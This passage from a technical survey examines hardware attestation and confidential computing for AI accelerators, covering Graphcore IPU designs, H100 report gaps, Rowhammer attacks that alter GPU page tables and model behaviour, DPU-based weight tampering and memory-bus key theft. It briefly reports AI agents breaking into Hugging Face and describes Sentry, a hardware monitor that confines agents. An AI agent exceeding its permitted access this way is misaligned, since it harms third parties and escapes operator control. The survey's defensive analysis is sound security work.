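4. The CCU generates one half of a key exchange and signs a report. The report covers the configuration, the manifest, the participants' certificates and the CCU's public number for the exchange.
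5. The host passes the report to the hospital, which checks it and calculates a shared secret. It uses this secret to encrypt the data keys and sends them to the CCU through the host.
6. The CCU decrypts the keys, loads them into the encryption engines and puts a small loader on each tile.
7. Each loader fetches its part of the program from the host's memory in blocks of up to one kilobyte. The encryption engines check and decrypt each block as it enters the chip.
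8. The tiles train the model and fetch encrypted records in the same way. At the end, the IPU encrypts the trained model with a key that only the chosen recipients can obtain.

The host's driver and other software relay every message but never hold a key that can decrypt one. The hospital can disconnect after step 5 because the CCU then has everything it needs.

The signed report contains the CCU's number for the key exchange, so only the CCU that signed the report could decrypt the hospital's keys. A relay attack, in which the host forwards the messages to another genuine IPU, would therefore not expose the records. As with a signed SPDM session, the hospital would still not know where that IPU was.

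Several organisations can train a model together with this method. Each one reviews the training script, compiles it, and confirms that it gets the same manifest as the others. It then encrypts its data with its own key and releases the key only after checking the attestation report. They still have to trust the compiler to translate the script correctly.

### Why a fixed program helps

An encryption engine can detect whether the host has altered a block, but not whether the block is the right one. Suppose the hospital has encrypted blocks 1, 2 and 3 with the same key, and the host delivers them in the order 1, 3, 2. All three pass the engine's check because they are authentic. Each block therefore also contains a unique number, and the tile's program specifies the expected order. When the tile requests block 2 and receives block 3, it raises a security exception, and the CCU can end the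 job.

This works because the IPU's compiler decides in advance which tile will read which block and when. The program's hash therefore covers the calculations and the data transfers, both within the chip and to the host's memory. The hospital can approve all of this once, before it releases a key.

On a general GPU, the host's software makes many of these decisions while the job is running, including which GPU program to start next, where to put its data and when to free memory. Graviton therefore has to authenticate each command and track each page, and a trusted CUDA library must stay active throughout the job. Vaswani and colleagues argue that on GPUs, the host's software keeps full control of execution and so must be trusted for correct results. Graviton shows that at least the kernel driver could lose this control, but only if the GPU and the library do more work.

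The IPU's tiles load data into on-chip memory before each phase of calculation, and access then takes a fixed time, so the IPU does not need caches or speculative execution to hide delays. Both have leaked secrets on other processors. Each job has the whole IPU to itself, so another customer's program cannot run beside it and measure its behaviour.

But the plan is rigid. In the mode that Vaswani and colleagues built, the hospital must prepare its data in advance and compile the complete job. They suggest that a host with a confidential VM or an SGX enclave could handle preprocessing and inference (using a trained model to answer requests), but they leave this for future work, and it would bring some host software back into the trusted computing base. The best evidence for excluding the host therefore concerns training jobs with a fixed structure, not chatbots that receive unpredictable requests.

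### What the host can still observe or deny

The host supplies the IPU's power, memory and network connection, so it keeps some influence even if all the cryptography works.

| What the host can do | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Watch memory access and PCIe traffic | It learns the size and number of data batches |
| Measure power use and the time each phase takes | It may learn something about the calculation |
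| Read the positions stored with a checkpoint, a saved state of the job | It learns how far the job has progressed |
| Refuse to start the job, or stop it | The hospital gets no model |
| Ask for keys at the wrong time, or deliver the wrong blocks | Decryption or a security check fails, and the job stops |
| Supply an old checkpoint when a job resumes | The job may repeat work, because the design does not guarantee the latest one |

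Vaswani and colleagues think that traffic, power and timing reveal little about typical machine-learning jobs. This is plausible for training, where each round processes a fixed-size batch in a fixed order, but less certain for other work. *Telekine* (Hunt, Jia and colleagues, 2020) criticises earlier proposals for protected GPU execution for not addressing such side channels, and demonstrates an attack. The IPU design excludes timing, power and traffic analysis from its guarantees, so the claim that little leaks is a judgement, and the hardware does not enforce it.

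An attacker with physical access to the prototype board, such as its owner, could also tap the connection between the CCU and the IPU to obtain keys in transit, or tamper with data travelling between two IPUs. Vaswani and colleagues propose moving the CCU onto the IPU chip and encrypting the links in a later generation.

### Results from the IPU prototype

Unlike Graviton and HIX, the IPU extensions exist in a manufactured chip. They take up less than 1% of it. Vaswani and colleagues tested one IPU on a development board, at a reduced clock speed of 900 MHz, by training three sizes of the image classifier ResNet on Cifar-10.

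The largest model, ResNet-110, took 1,123 seconds in trusted mode and 1,089 seconds without it, an overhead of 3%. The smallest had an overhead of 58%. The papers' summaries give an overhead of less than 5%, which holds only for the large model. Loading keys and settings into the encryption engines took almost all of the extra time, and encrypted transfers took only 1.3% of it. Vaswani and colleagues attribute the delay to unfinished firmware and expect it to be negligible for models that take days or weeks to train.

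They also ran the same models on a 48-core AMD virtual machine with SEV-SNP. With protection enabled on both systems, the IPU was 13 to 17 times faster. It was also 12 to 20 times faster without protection, so the gap mostly reflects the advantage of an accelerator over a general-purpose processor.

The prototype left out some of the design. Its loader did not check the hash of the decrypted program against the manifest, which was the final check that the tiles had received the approved program. The prototype also could not securely resume a job from a checkpoint, and it used only one of the board's two IPUs. The developers confirmed that the security features behaved as specified, but left trying to break them for later work.

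| Design | What changes | The ordinary kernel driver | The accelerator's own attestation key | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graviton | The GPU's command processor and PCIe controller | Excluded | Yes | Emulation, 17% to 33% overhead |
| HIX | The host's processor and PCIe controller | Replaced by an attested driver, which is trusted | None described | Emulation, 26.8% average overhead |
| IPU extensions | The accelerator, its board and its compiler | Excluded | Yes, in a separate chip on the board | Working chip, 3% to 58% overhead |

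### Commercial accelerators

None of these designs was a product when its developers described it. The GC200 was on sale, but Vaswani and colleagues tested the extensions on a non-production board and wrote that significant work remained before commercial use.

NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs rely on a kernel driver that the tenant runs and measures in a confidential VM. Vaswani and colleagues wanted a design that also worked with host processors that don't support confidential VMs, and they wrote in 2023 that no other accelerator proposal achieved this.

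Encrypting the PCIe connection, as TDISP does with IDE, would not achieve this either, because the encryption ends at the host's processor and the hospital would again need trusted software there. Vaswani and colleagues did expect link encryption to be more efficient than their own method and easier for application developers, because programs would not have to number their encrypted blocks.

The evidence for AMD is mixed. The SPDM report from the Alveo MA35D video accelerator describes the card's firmware but does not stop a hostile driver from accessing a customer's data. SEV-TIO is a feature of AMD's host processors and does not show which AMD accelerators can work with it. In 2018, Volos and colleagues noted that AMD's MxGPU technology divided a GPU's resources in hardware but still relied on system software to assign the parts to virtual machines.

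The table separates what the evidence supports from what remains open.

| Accelerator | Own attestation key | Host driver |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper GPUs | Yes | Trusted; a tenant can measure it in a confidential VM |
| AMD Alveo MA35D | Reports measurements, but does not supply a certificate over SPDM | Not needed for the report; its role in protecting data is open |
| AMD Instinct GPUs, Google TPUs, Amazon Inferentia | Open | Open |

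Where a feature is marked "open", the chip may still have it, and its maker may have documented it. Vaswani and colleagues name Google's TPU and Amazon's Inferentia as accelerators that handle sensitive data but do not examine the chips' security hardware, so their work cannot be used to rank these chips against NVIDIA's.

"Confidential" AI computing can describe either a system that trusts a measured driver in a confidential VM or a chip that does not trust the driver. To tell which one a cloud provider is offering, the hospital would need the provider to specify where the accelerator's private key is, which software receives the session keys, and whether the driver can change the accelerator's memory mapping after attestation.

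## What can change after the report is signed

Suppose the hospital's verifier approves a GPU at 10:00 and the hospital sends it records until 18:00. The report describes the GPU as it was when the chip signed it, and much of its content dates from start-up. The hospital can link the report to a session to confirm that it is still using the same chip at 18:00, but the chip's state may have changed. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use.

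The H100's report covers only firmware and settings. It leaves out most of what determines an AI model's answers, including the model's weights (the numbers learned in training).

| Part of the GPU's state | In the H100's report? | Can it change during a job? |
|---|---|---|
| Factory fuses | Yes | Normally not |
| Firmware | Yes | Normally not before the next reset |
| Security settings | Yes, if the chip measures them | Some can |
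| GPU programs, such as the one that multiplies matrices | No | Yes |
| Model weights | No | Yes |
| Page tables, which control access to memory | No | Yes |
| Patient records and results | No | Yes |

If an attacker changes something listed in the last four rows, the report is still accurate. The chip can sign a new report a second later, and that one will also pass.

### Flawed firmware and version floors

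A correct measurement shows that the firmware is what the maker released, but that release may contain a flaw. The same is true of the host processor's firmware. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies of security flaws in AMD's and Intel's confidential VM technologies and note that a compromised VM also undermines the GPU's protection.

In a rollback, an attacker loads an old, genuine release to bring back a flaw that the maker has already fixed. The usual defence is a version floor, the oldest version that a chip or verifier will accept.

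A minimum firmware version enforced by the chip stops older firmware from running. The H100's fuses, for example, record which firmware versions NVIDIA has revoked. But nobody can restore a blown fuse, so a maker has reason to wait until it is sure the new release works before raising the minimum. A minimum set in the verifier's rules is easier to raise. The old firmware can still run, but the hospital won't send records to it.

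Raising either floor takes time. Suppose researchers discover a hole in version 8 on 1 March, the maker releases version 9 on 20 March, and the hospital raises its floor on 27 March. For 26 days, a GPU with version 8 passes every check even though people know how to attack it. The hospital also needs separate floors for the firmware in the card's flash memory, the firmware that the driver loads, and the host processor's firmware, because one can be current while another is outdated.

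An attacker could also wait for the GPU to pass with version 9, then reset it and load version 8. According to Gu and colleagues, the H100's security processor can trigger a reset that deletes the session keys and wipes the GPU's memory. The hospital's VM would then lose its connection, and it should require a new report before opening another. An inspector who collects one report a day doesn't keep a connection open, so he could miss the rollback unless the chip also signed a value that changed at every reset, such as a counter.

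Floors work only for flaws that a new version can repair. Some flaws are in the memory chips themselves.

### GPUBreach: changing memory without permission

Memory chips store bits as small electric charges in rows of cells. If a program makes the chip open one row many thousands of times in quick succession, neighbouring rows can leak enough charge to change some of their bits. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program alter memory it has no permission to write. The attacker doesn't have to control the driver or find a flaw in the firmware.

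*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan et al., 2026) used Rowhammer to alter the page tables of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory that cloud companies also rent out. The attacker could run only unprivileged CUDA programs. The card's error-correcting code (ECC), which repairs small memory errors, was off. This is realistic, because two cloud providers offered such cards with ECC off by default. Turning ECC on uses about 6% of the memory and can slow the card by up to 10%.

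Once the attacker's program controlled its own page tables, it could read and write all of the GPU's memory. The researchers then attacked three targets:

- They changed one instruction in the GPU's copy of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. Five image classifiers, which had been right 57% to 80% of the time, fell to about 0.1%, no better than guessing among a thousand categories. The classifiers did not crash, and their running times changed by less than 7%.
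- They recovered a private key from another program's memory in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges.
- They gained root access to the host, meaning full administrator control.

The cuBLAS attack is the clearest example of a change that attestation would not detect. Users cannot normally inspect the code in a GPU's memory, and checks of the library file on disk and the model's weights would both pass. The H100's report covers neither the library nor the page tables, so a similar attack on a card with attestation would leave its report unchanged.

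The root attack worked even though the researchers left the IOMMU on, which limited the GPU to the host memory that the driver had shared with it. They found dozens of places where the kernel driver uses, without checking, values that the GPU writes to this memory. By writing false values, the attacker could corrupt the driver and then the rest of the operating system. A non-malicious driver that was correctly measured when it loaded can therefore be compromised from the GPU while its recorded hash stays the same.

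Lin and colleagues confirmed the driver flaws in releases from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. They repeated the host attack on two other cards, an L4 and a laptop RTX 3080, but simulated the memory errors because they observed no real ones on those cards. They list the effect of NVIDIA's confidential mode as unknown. The driver flaws are probably easier to repair than the memory, because NVIDIA could make the driver check every value it receives from the GPU.

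### GPUThor: getting past error correction

NVIDIA's main advice against Rowhammer was to turn on ECC. On the A6000, ECC appears to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which is enough to correct one changed bit or to detect, but not correct, two. Three changed bits can look like a single error in a different bit. The card then changes that fourth bit, records a successful correction and keeps using the wrong data.

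Earlier attacks changed too few bits for this to matter. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a more intense method and tested it on the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, which all use GDDR6 memory. With ECC off, the method changed between about 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte, compared with 758 for the best earlier attack.

They could test ECC only on the A6000, because they rented the other three from a cloud provider that didn't let them turn it on. In four sections of the A6000's memory they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one that it missed. They obtained root access to the host with both kinds:

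| | Error that ECC detects | Error that ECC misses |
|---|---|---|
| Number found | 94, of which 26 were usable | 1, which was usable |
| What the card does | Stops all GPU programs, but only after about 10 milliseconds | Continues as normal |
| Root access to the host | Yes, with the IOMMU off | Yes, even with the IOMMU on |

Preparing the attack took four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack gained root access on all four cards with ECC on, but the paper demonstrates this only on the A6000. The researchers informed NVIDIA on 29 April 2026, and NVIDIA published a security notice 114 days later, on 21 August. Until then, most customers had no reason to doubt NVIDIA's advice to use ECC against Rowhammer.

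An administrator who watches the number of corrected errors for signs of an attack could miss one. Lin and colleagues found that this counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then mostly stops rising. The administrator also reads the counter through the driver, so a malicious driver could hide the count.

None of this shows that Rowhammer works on an H100. The H100 uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and GPUThor changed no bits on the HBM cards the researchers tried, nor on cards with GDDR6X or newer GDDR6 memory. This is reassuring but does not prove the H100 is safe, because a better method raised the number of changed bits per gigabyte about 150-fold on the A6000, a card researchers had already studied. According to the GPUBreach paper, NVIDIA's 2025 Rowhammer notice suggested that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be affected.

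Both papers recommend stronger protection in hardware. One option is to store a cryptographic code with each page-table entry, so that the GPU would detect a changed entry before using it. Another is to count how often a program opens each row of memory and refresh the neighbouring rows before errors occur.

### Eclypsium: changing a model through a network processor

In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium showed that an attacker could also change a model from a data processing unit (DPU) in the same server. A DPU is a network processor with its own software and access to the machine's memory. CNN's report, carried by Scripps News, describes two tests. In one, the researchers changed a model's weights and greatly increased the probability it gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, a model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

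The attack took less than a minute, and the user saw no sign of it. It required network access to either the DPU or the server's management controller, and it worked only if certain security settings had been disabled. The attack therefore shows what can happen on a badly configured server, but not how common such servers are.

NVIDIA replied that it "did not identify anything the industry wasn't previously aware of" and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Joe FitzPatrick, one of two independent experts CNN consulted, agreed that the attack was fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks, but he saw no reason to doubt the results. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes NVIDIA as a partner in the demonstration. Eclypsium sells firmware and hardware protection, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, though this doesn't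 make the results less credible.

The GPU's report would not reveal this attack, because the attacker does not need to change the GPU's firmware. A confidential VM should help, since the host's processor prevents devices such as the DPU from reading or writing the VM's private memory. CNN did not report whether the demonstration used one, so the demonstration is not evidence against confidential VMs. It does show that the hospital should ask which other devices in the server can reach its model, since a correct GPU report does not include that information.

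### How well an H100 shuts out the host

Confidential mode is meant to keep the host from interfering after the check. The report shows that the mode is on, but not how well it works, so Gu and colleagues measured this on an H100. They first tested the GPU's registers, small storage locations that control the chip and show its status. The host normally reaches them through a 16-megabyte window of addresses. They read the whole window four bytes at a time, first with confidential mode off and then with it on, making about 4.2 million reads each time.

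| Result of a read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| Error | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of fields with a non-zero value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042, so the firewall hides nearly everything that the host could otherwise see. The remaining fields are harder to judge because NVIDIA does not document most of them. Gu and colleagues have asked NVIDIA to explain what these fields do and why the host needs them. The test only read the registers, so it doesn't show which ones the host could change.

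Gu and colleagues then examined six routes that data takes between the VM and the GPU. The GPU's firewall also blocks the host from the protected region of GPU memory, so all six routes pass through ordinary memory that the host can read and alter.

| Route | What is protected | What the host can still see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's management processor | The contents of commands and replies | Queue positions and message headers |
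| Memory transfers through that processor | The data | The timing, which may reveal the size |
| Reports of memory faults | The contents | A pointer that moves when a fault occurs |
| Memory shared between processor and GPU | Most commands and queues | Some queue entries and completion signals |
| Erasure of freed memory | The commands, against tampering | The commands' contents, and the completion signals |
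| CUDA jobs | Unknown, because the software is closed | Unknown |

In the first route, the shared memory includes an unencrypted table of 129 addresses. The host can use this table to find every slot in the command and reply queues, including the positions it might change to disrupt the order of commands.

The erasure route has a similar weakness. When the GPU finishes erasing a piece of memory, it sends a completion signal that the host can alter. A false signal might lead the driver to reuse memory that still contains somebody's data, although Gu and colleagues do not report achieving this.

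Other protections continue during the job. Each encrypted transfer uses a higher value than the last, so the GPU rejects an old transfer if the host resends it. The GPU also stops its computing units from using unprotected memory once they have used the protected region. That rule might obstruct the last stage of GPUBreach, in which a GPU program writes to the host's memory, but it might not protect other data in the protected region.

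These measurements come from one GPU model with two driver releases, 550.54.15 and 570.86.15, and later releases may behave differently. They also cover only an attacker outside the VM, not a malicious driver inside it.

### Repeating the check

The simplest remedy is to request a new report at regular intervals. The hospital can then calculate how long a bad GPU could go unnoticed. Suppose it requests a report every T seconds, and waits D seconds for an answer before it treats silence as failure. The worst case is an attacker who loads old firmware just after one report and then blocks the next:

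longest exposure = T + D

If the attack is equally likely to begin at any moment, the average exposure is T/2 + D. The table assumes that the hospital waits 30 seconds for each answer and sends three patient records per second.

| Interval between checks | Longest exposure | Records sent | Average exposure | Records sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3,630 seconds | 10,890 | 1,830 seconds | 5,490 |
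| 10 minutes | 630 seconds | 1,890 | 330 seconds | 990 |
| 1 minute | 90 seconds | 270 | 60 seconds | 180 |

Checking every minute instead of every hour cuts the worst-case exposure by about 97%. At intervals under a minute, the wait for a reply to each check makes up a growing share of the exposure, and shortening that wait causes more false alarms. The hospital can reduce the harm from wrong answers by holding each answer until the next check succeeds, but it cannot take back a record that has already leaked.

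An attacker can also make a change and undo it between two checks. If checks run exactly every ten minutes, an attacker who knows the schedule can always avoid them. If they run at random, ten minutes apart on average, a change that lasts one minute has only about a one in ten chance of overlapping with a check. Registers that the chip can extend but not rewind help because they keep a record of a change after the attacker has undone it.

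These figures apply only to changes that appear in the report. If a chip hashes its firmware at start-up and repeats the stored hash in every report, a new report will reveal a restart with different firmware, but not a change to the running copy. For this reason, the draft Open Compute Project design requires a fresh measurement each time. More frequent reports would not reveal changes to page tables, GPU programs or weights, because the reports contain no measurements of them. Hashing the weights on the GPU would supply the missing measurement for weights only.

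### Checking the path a program takes

Control-flow attestation checks what a program does while it runs. Before the job, the verifier maps every permitted jump from one piece of code to another. During the job, a measuring program records the jumps that occur, and the verifier compares the record with this map.

*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to jobs that use both a CPU and a GPU. Earlier checks on GPU programs confirmed only that the code was correct when it was loaded. Other researchers had since shown that specially crafted input could overflow a GPU program's memory and make it jump to the wrong place without changing the code.

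A GPU runs thousands of threads, or parallel streams of instructions, and recording all of them would produce far too much data. NVIDIA GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, which normally execute the same instruction together, so WarpGuard makes one record per warp instead of 32. It also records each point where the processor starts a GPU program, and checks which program it started and with what settings, because an attacker could swap one genuine program for another. In a robot, for example, the attacker could replace the obstacle detector with a genuine model for a different task, which might rarely report an obstacle.

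The prototype ran on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA board for robots and similar devices, and detected a reproduction of the overflow attack. Lindenmeier and colleagues describe the prototype's overhead as moderate across several benchmarks and eight AI workloads.

WarpGuard trusts the operating system, the GPU driver, CUDA and the measuring program, so it does not solve the problem of an untrusted driver. A malicious driver could start a different program and supply a record of the expected one. WarpGuard is meant for a machine with trustworthy system software and a vulnerable application. It might help the hospital if the hospital has already measured its driver, but it would not help an inspector whose adversary controls all of this software.

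It would probably also miss the main attacks described above. A neural network usually performs the same sequence of operations whatever its weights are, so changing them would not change the recorded path. In GPUBreach, the attacker disabled a conditional jump in cuBLAS, so the program always continued to the next instruction. The map allows that step because the program would also take it whenever the jump's condition was false.

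### Watching from separate hardware

If software on the host cannot be trusted to monitor itself, a separate chip could monitor it. NVIDIA has announced a product along these lines called Sentry. ITPro's *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack* describes it as part of a system for controlling AI agents, which are models that can use tools and act on other computers. Another part, OpenShell, runs each agent in a restricted environment and limits the files, networks and passwords it can use. Sentry monitors the agent from hardware, and stops and isolates the agent if it exceeds those limits.

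The headline refers to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. An NVIDIA vice president said the system "could have stopped the breach" if AI laboratories had been using it for their tests. That is the seller's own judgement, and ITPro reports no independent test.

Sentry may be useful against an agent that takes over the host, since the agent would also have to defeat a second computer. But it records an agent's actions and its use of tools and data, which addresses a different problem from most of those in this section. ITPro doesn't describe any check of the GPU's page tables, programs or weights. A model with altered weights that gives bad medical advice may stay within every limit the operator has set.

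Attackers can also target a separate chip. Eclypsium's researchers reached the model through a processor outside the host's operating system, and told CNN that the effectiveness of security controls "depends on how they are configured and used". Before a remote verifier could rely on Sentry's records, Sentry would have to sign them and prove its identity and what firmware it runs, much as the GPU does.

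## Physical attacks, manufacturer keys and attestation without them

Most of the attacks described so far need only software or a network connection. A person who can open the server can also swap a card, cut the power at a chosen moment, or attach a device that records the signals between two chips. Flashbots, a company that builds infrastructure for the Ethereum blockchain, notes that such an attacker may want the attestation keys, because anyone who has them can forge reports.

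### Which connections an attacker can tap

The H100's memory is in the same package as the GPU, so an attacker has no socket or cable between them to tap. NVIDIA encrypts the PCIe traffic of Hopper GPUs but not the NVLink traffic between them. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a user asked whether a physical attack could expose the NVLink data. The answer was yes, although an attacker might struggle to find equipment that can decode NVLink, because the technology is proprietary.

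The host processor's main memory is easier to reach. It sits on removable modules, and an attacker can fit a circuit board called an interposer between a module and its slot. The processor encrypts this memory deterministically. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. Suppose an address holds either "yes" or "no", which the processor encrypts as 7f and c2. An attacker who records 7f, c2, 7f knows that the first and third values are equal. If he learns that 7f means "yes", he can read that address without the key for as long as that key is in use.

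Researchers disclosed three attacks with interposers in 2025:

| Attack | Type of memory | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory | Read and write access to memory that SGX protects |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records encrypted traffic | SGX attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer standard | Records encrypted traffic | Attestation keys for SGX and TDX |

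### TEE.fail

TEE.fail matters most for accelerators because it works against TDX, which the hospital might use to measure its GPU driver. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues report that their equipment, much of it second-hand, cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of a comparable set-up at about $170,000. They tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon Scalable processors and AMD's Zen 5. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) also lists fourth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6.

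The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The equipment can monitor only one memory channel at a time, but this is a minor limit because the attacker can use the operating system to choose where data goes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the time needed at about 15 minutes.

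Chuang and colleagues extracted the Provisioning Certification Key from Intel machines whose status was "UpToDate", meaning that Intel's service knew of no missing security update. This key vouches for the keys that sign SGX and TDX reports, so they could use it to produce a signed report with any measurements they liked on an unprotected computer. Even a verifier that rejects all outdated firmware would accept such a report.

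On AMD processors, the researchers took a signing key from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, while it ran in a confidential VM. This key belonged to an application, whereas the Intel key belonged to the attestation system itself. AMD's newest processors have a feature that hides a VM's encrypted memory from the host's software, but it does not hide the signals on the memory bus.

Protecting the attestation keys alone would not be enough. In another test, Chuang and colleagues took an application's private key directly from an SGX enclave belonging to Secret, a blockchain system, and used it to obtain the master key that protects data across the whole network.

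### A genuine report from somebody else's GPU

Chuang and colleagues also passed attestation for NVIDIA's confidential computing while their GPU workloads ran outside any protected environment. They demonstrated this with an application for running programming notebooks and another for chatting with a language model. Both relied on dstack, a tool for putting software into TDX virtual machines.

The attackers forged the processor's report with the stolen Intel key and presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. The GPU's own key stayed in the GPU. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* describes stolen attestation keys that an attacker can use to compromise NVIDIA's system, but those keys come from the processor.

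If an attacker stole the Intel key, linking the two reports would give the hospital little protection. The hospital relies on the processor's report as evidence that an unaltered driver is running, but the attacker could put the approved driver's measurement into that report while running another driver. Including a hash of the GPU report in the processor's user-data field would not help, because the attacker could sign any hash. Intel could revoke the stolen key's certificate, but only after someone discovered the theft, and a forged report contains no sign of it.

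### Why the makers will not repair it

Intel replied that the new research did not change its position that its guarantees exclude this type of physical attack. In an earlier notice about WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel explained that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality, and no protection against alteration or replay, when the attacker has physical access. It therefore did not plan to assign either attack a CVE, the usual public identifier for a vulnerability. Some newer Xeons have an optional integrity mode, which Intel recommends as a defense against attacks like Battering RAM. This mode is unlikely to help against TEE.fail, which only reads memory traffic and does not alter it.

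AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings, according to CyberInsider. NVIDIA could not repair the processors' memory encryption, but it could make it harder for a machine to pass off another machine's report as its own.

Existing processors will probably stay vulnerable. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the encryption engine with a microcode update. Intel's older SGX for personal computers used encryption that varied with every write, but it could protect only 512 megabytes, compared with up to a terabyte on servers. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026.

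### Guards as part of the security argument

The usual defence of these exclusions is that strangers cannot walk into a large data centre. The Ritual engineer's essay describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's sites. An attacker would have to bring in equipment, fit it to a running server and retrieve the data, and several people would probably notice. This is a good argument for a hospital that rents from a large provider, but the guards do not protect an inspector against a data centre's owner, because the owner employs them.

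The argument also assumes that the hospital knows its machine is inside the guarded building. A TDX report identifies a genuine processor but does not give its location. The essay notes that Google publishes the start-up firmware for its confidential VMs, so someone could run the same firmware in a basement and get a report that looks exactly like one from Google's data centre. When the essay was written, Google did not sign any statement that a particular TDX or SEV-SNP machine was its own.

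Intel has proposed a remedy called Platform Ownership Endorsement. Every TDX report contains the processor's identifier, and the operator signs a statement that it controls that processor. The hospital could then insist on Google's signature. A factory reset gives the processor a new identifier and invalidates the old statements, so a thief could not keep using a key stolen before the reset. When the essay appeared, the scheme was optional and its software had not shipped. It would also depend on the operator's honesty, since an operator could sign for a machine in an unguarded room.

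Chuang and colleagues suggest a narrower version, in which users approve individual processors they know are in secure places. They report that several blockchain services are introducing either this kind of approval or checks on the machine's location.

### What the chip maker must be trusted for

Guards and ownership statements protect the machine, but the hospital still depends on the chip's manufacturer. *Lessons Learned from Blockchain Applications of Trusted Execution Environments* (2022) notes that security models generally trust the manufacturer. The paper says it is fairly safe to assume that a manufacturer would not attack its own products indiscriminately, but warns against ignoring the risk entirely. An attack on one selected customer would be more plausible, because it would be less likely to ruin the manufacturer's reputation.

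NVIDIA has several roles in GPU attestation, each with its own signing key. The table shows what someone could do with each key after stealing it or obtaining it through a court or government order.

| NVIDIA's job | What the key would allow | What might still expose the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying each GPU's identity key | An ordinary computer could pass as a genuine GPU | A separate inventory of the GPUs that exist |
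| Signing firmware | A genuine GPU would run altered firmware | A measurement that matches no reference value |
| Publishing reference values | The verifier would accept the hash of altered firmware | An independent copy of the approved list |
| Answering revocation requests | A revoked certificate would appear to be good | An independent list of revoked certificates |
| Signing the remote verifier's results | Any GPU would appear to pass | A second verifier that checks the original report |

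The keys are more dangerous together. With only the firmware key, an attacker could get altered firmware past secure boot, but the report would contain an unfamiliar hash unless they had altered the code that makes the measurements. If they also had the key for reference values, they could approve that hash themselves. The hospital would then see a genuine chip, a valid signature and an approved measurement.

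Stealing a key for certifying GPUs would also do more damage than extracting a key from one machine. An extracted key lets the attacker impersonate that machine, and the maker can revoke its certificate. With the certifying key, he could certify any number of nonexistent GPUs. If NVIDIA then revoked that key's certificate, genuine GPUs that depended on it would also fail attestation until they received new certificates.

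A dishonest manufacturer could keep a copy of the secret it burns into each chip, and a customer cannot test whether it did. Graphcore's self-generated secret avoids this danger, but the customer still has to trust that the chip works that way. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an earlier paper by Gu and colleagues, shows how much a customer would have to examine, because confidential mode required changes to the CUDA software, NVIDIA's drivers and several hardware engines. Only the kernel module is open source.

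The essay considers what a government might compel companies to hand over. A United States national security letter demands records and usually forbids the recipient to tell the customer. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. With a cloud company's help, investigators could capture a VM's encrypted data, and with keys from Intel or AMD they might be able to read it. The essay calls reading the data speculative, because it assumes that the chip makers keep the root keys of the processors they sell. The essay also does not establish that such a letter could lawfully be used to demand signing keys.

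### What an independent certificate adds

A second organisation's signature can make it harder for one company to deceive everybody. Help Net Security's *DigiCert brings independent trust validation to confidential computing environments* reports that DigiCert, which issues website certificates, will certify workloads and computing environments in Google Cloud. The hospital could then require signatures from both companies, so a thief who had only Google's key would fail the check.

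DigiCert's signature would not replace the chip maker's. An outside certifier cannot inspect a processor's internals, so its conclusions about the hardware rest on evidence that the hardware signs with the maker's keys. If the maker has certified a false key, the certifier is likely to accept it too. The announcement describes the service as a complement to the provider's own attestation and does not mention GPUs.

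### SAGE: attestation with a stopwatch

Another approach avoids relying on a secret in the accelerator. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) gives the GPU a calculation that takes all of its capacity and measures how long it needs. If the GPU does any extra work to hide tampering, it finishes late. SAGE was built for NVIDIA's A100, the data-centre GPU that preceded the H100, and appeared at a peer-reviewed conference in 2023.

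The verifier runs in an SGX enclave on the same host, and the check works like this:

1. The enclave loads a program called the verification function onto the GPU.
2. It sends an unpredictable number to each of the A100's 108 multiprocessors, the blocks of arithmetic units that do the work.
3. Each multiprocessor uses its number to choose which parts of the verification function to read, and in what order. It combines what it reads into a checksum.
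4. The GPU adds up the results and returns the total.
5. The enclave performs the same calculation and checks both the total and the time.
6. If both are right, the enclave and the GPU agree on a secret key. They use the checksum to authenticate the exchange, because for a short time nobody else can know it.
7. The verification function hashes the hospital's program. The enclave compares the hash with the expected value, and the verification function then starts the program directly.

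The unpredictable numbers serve as nonces. An attacker could still keep a clean copy of the verification function in memory and calculate the checksum from that copy while running an altered version. In the full design, the code therefore uses the current checksum to rewrite some of its own instructions as it runs. The attacker would have to make every change in both copies, which takes time.

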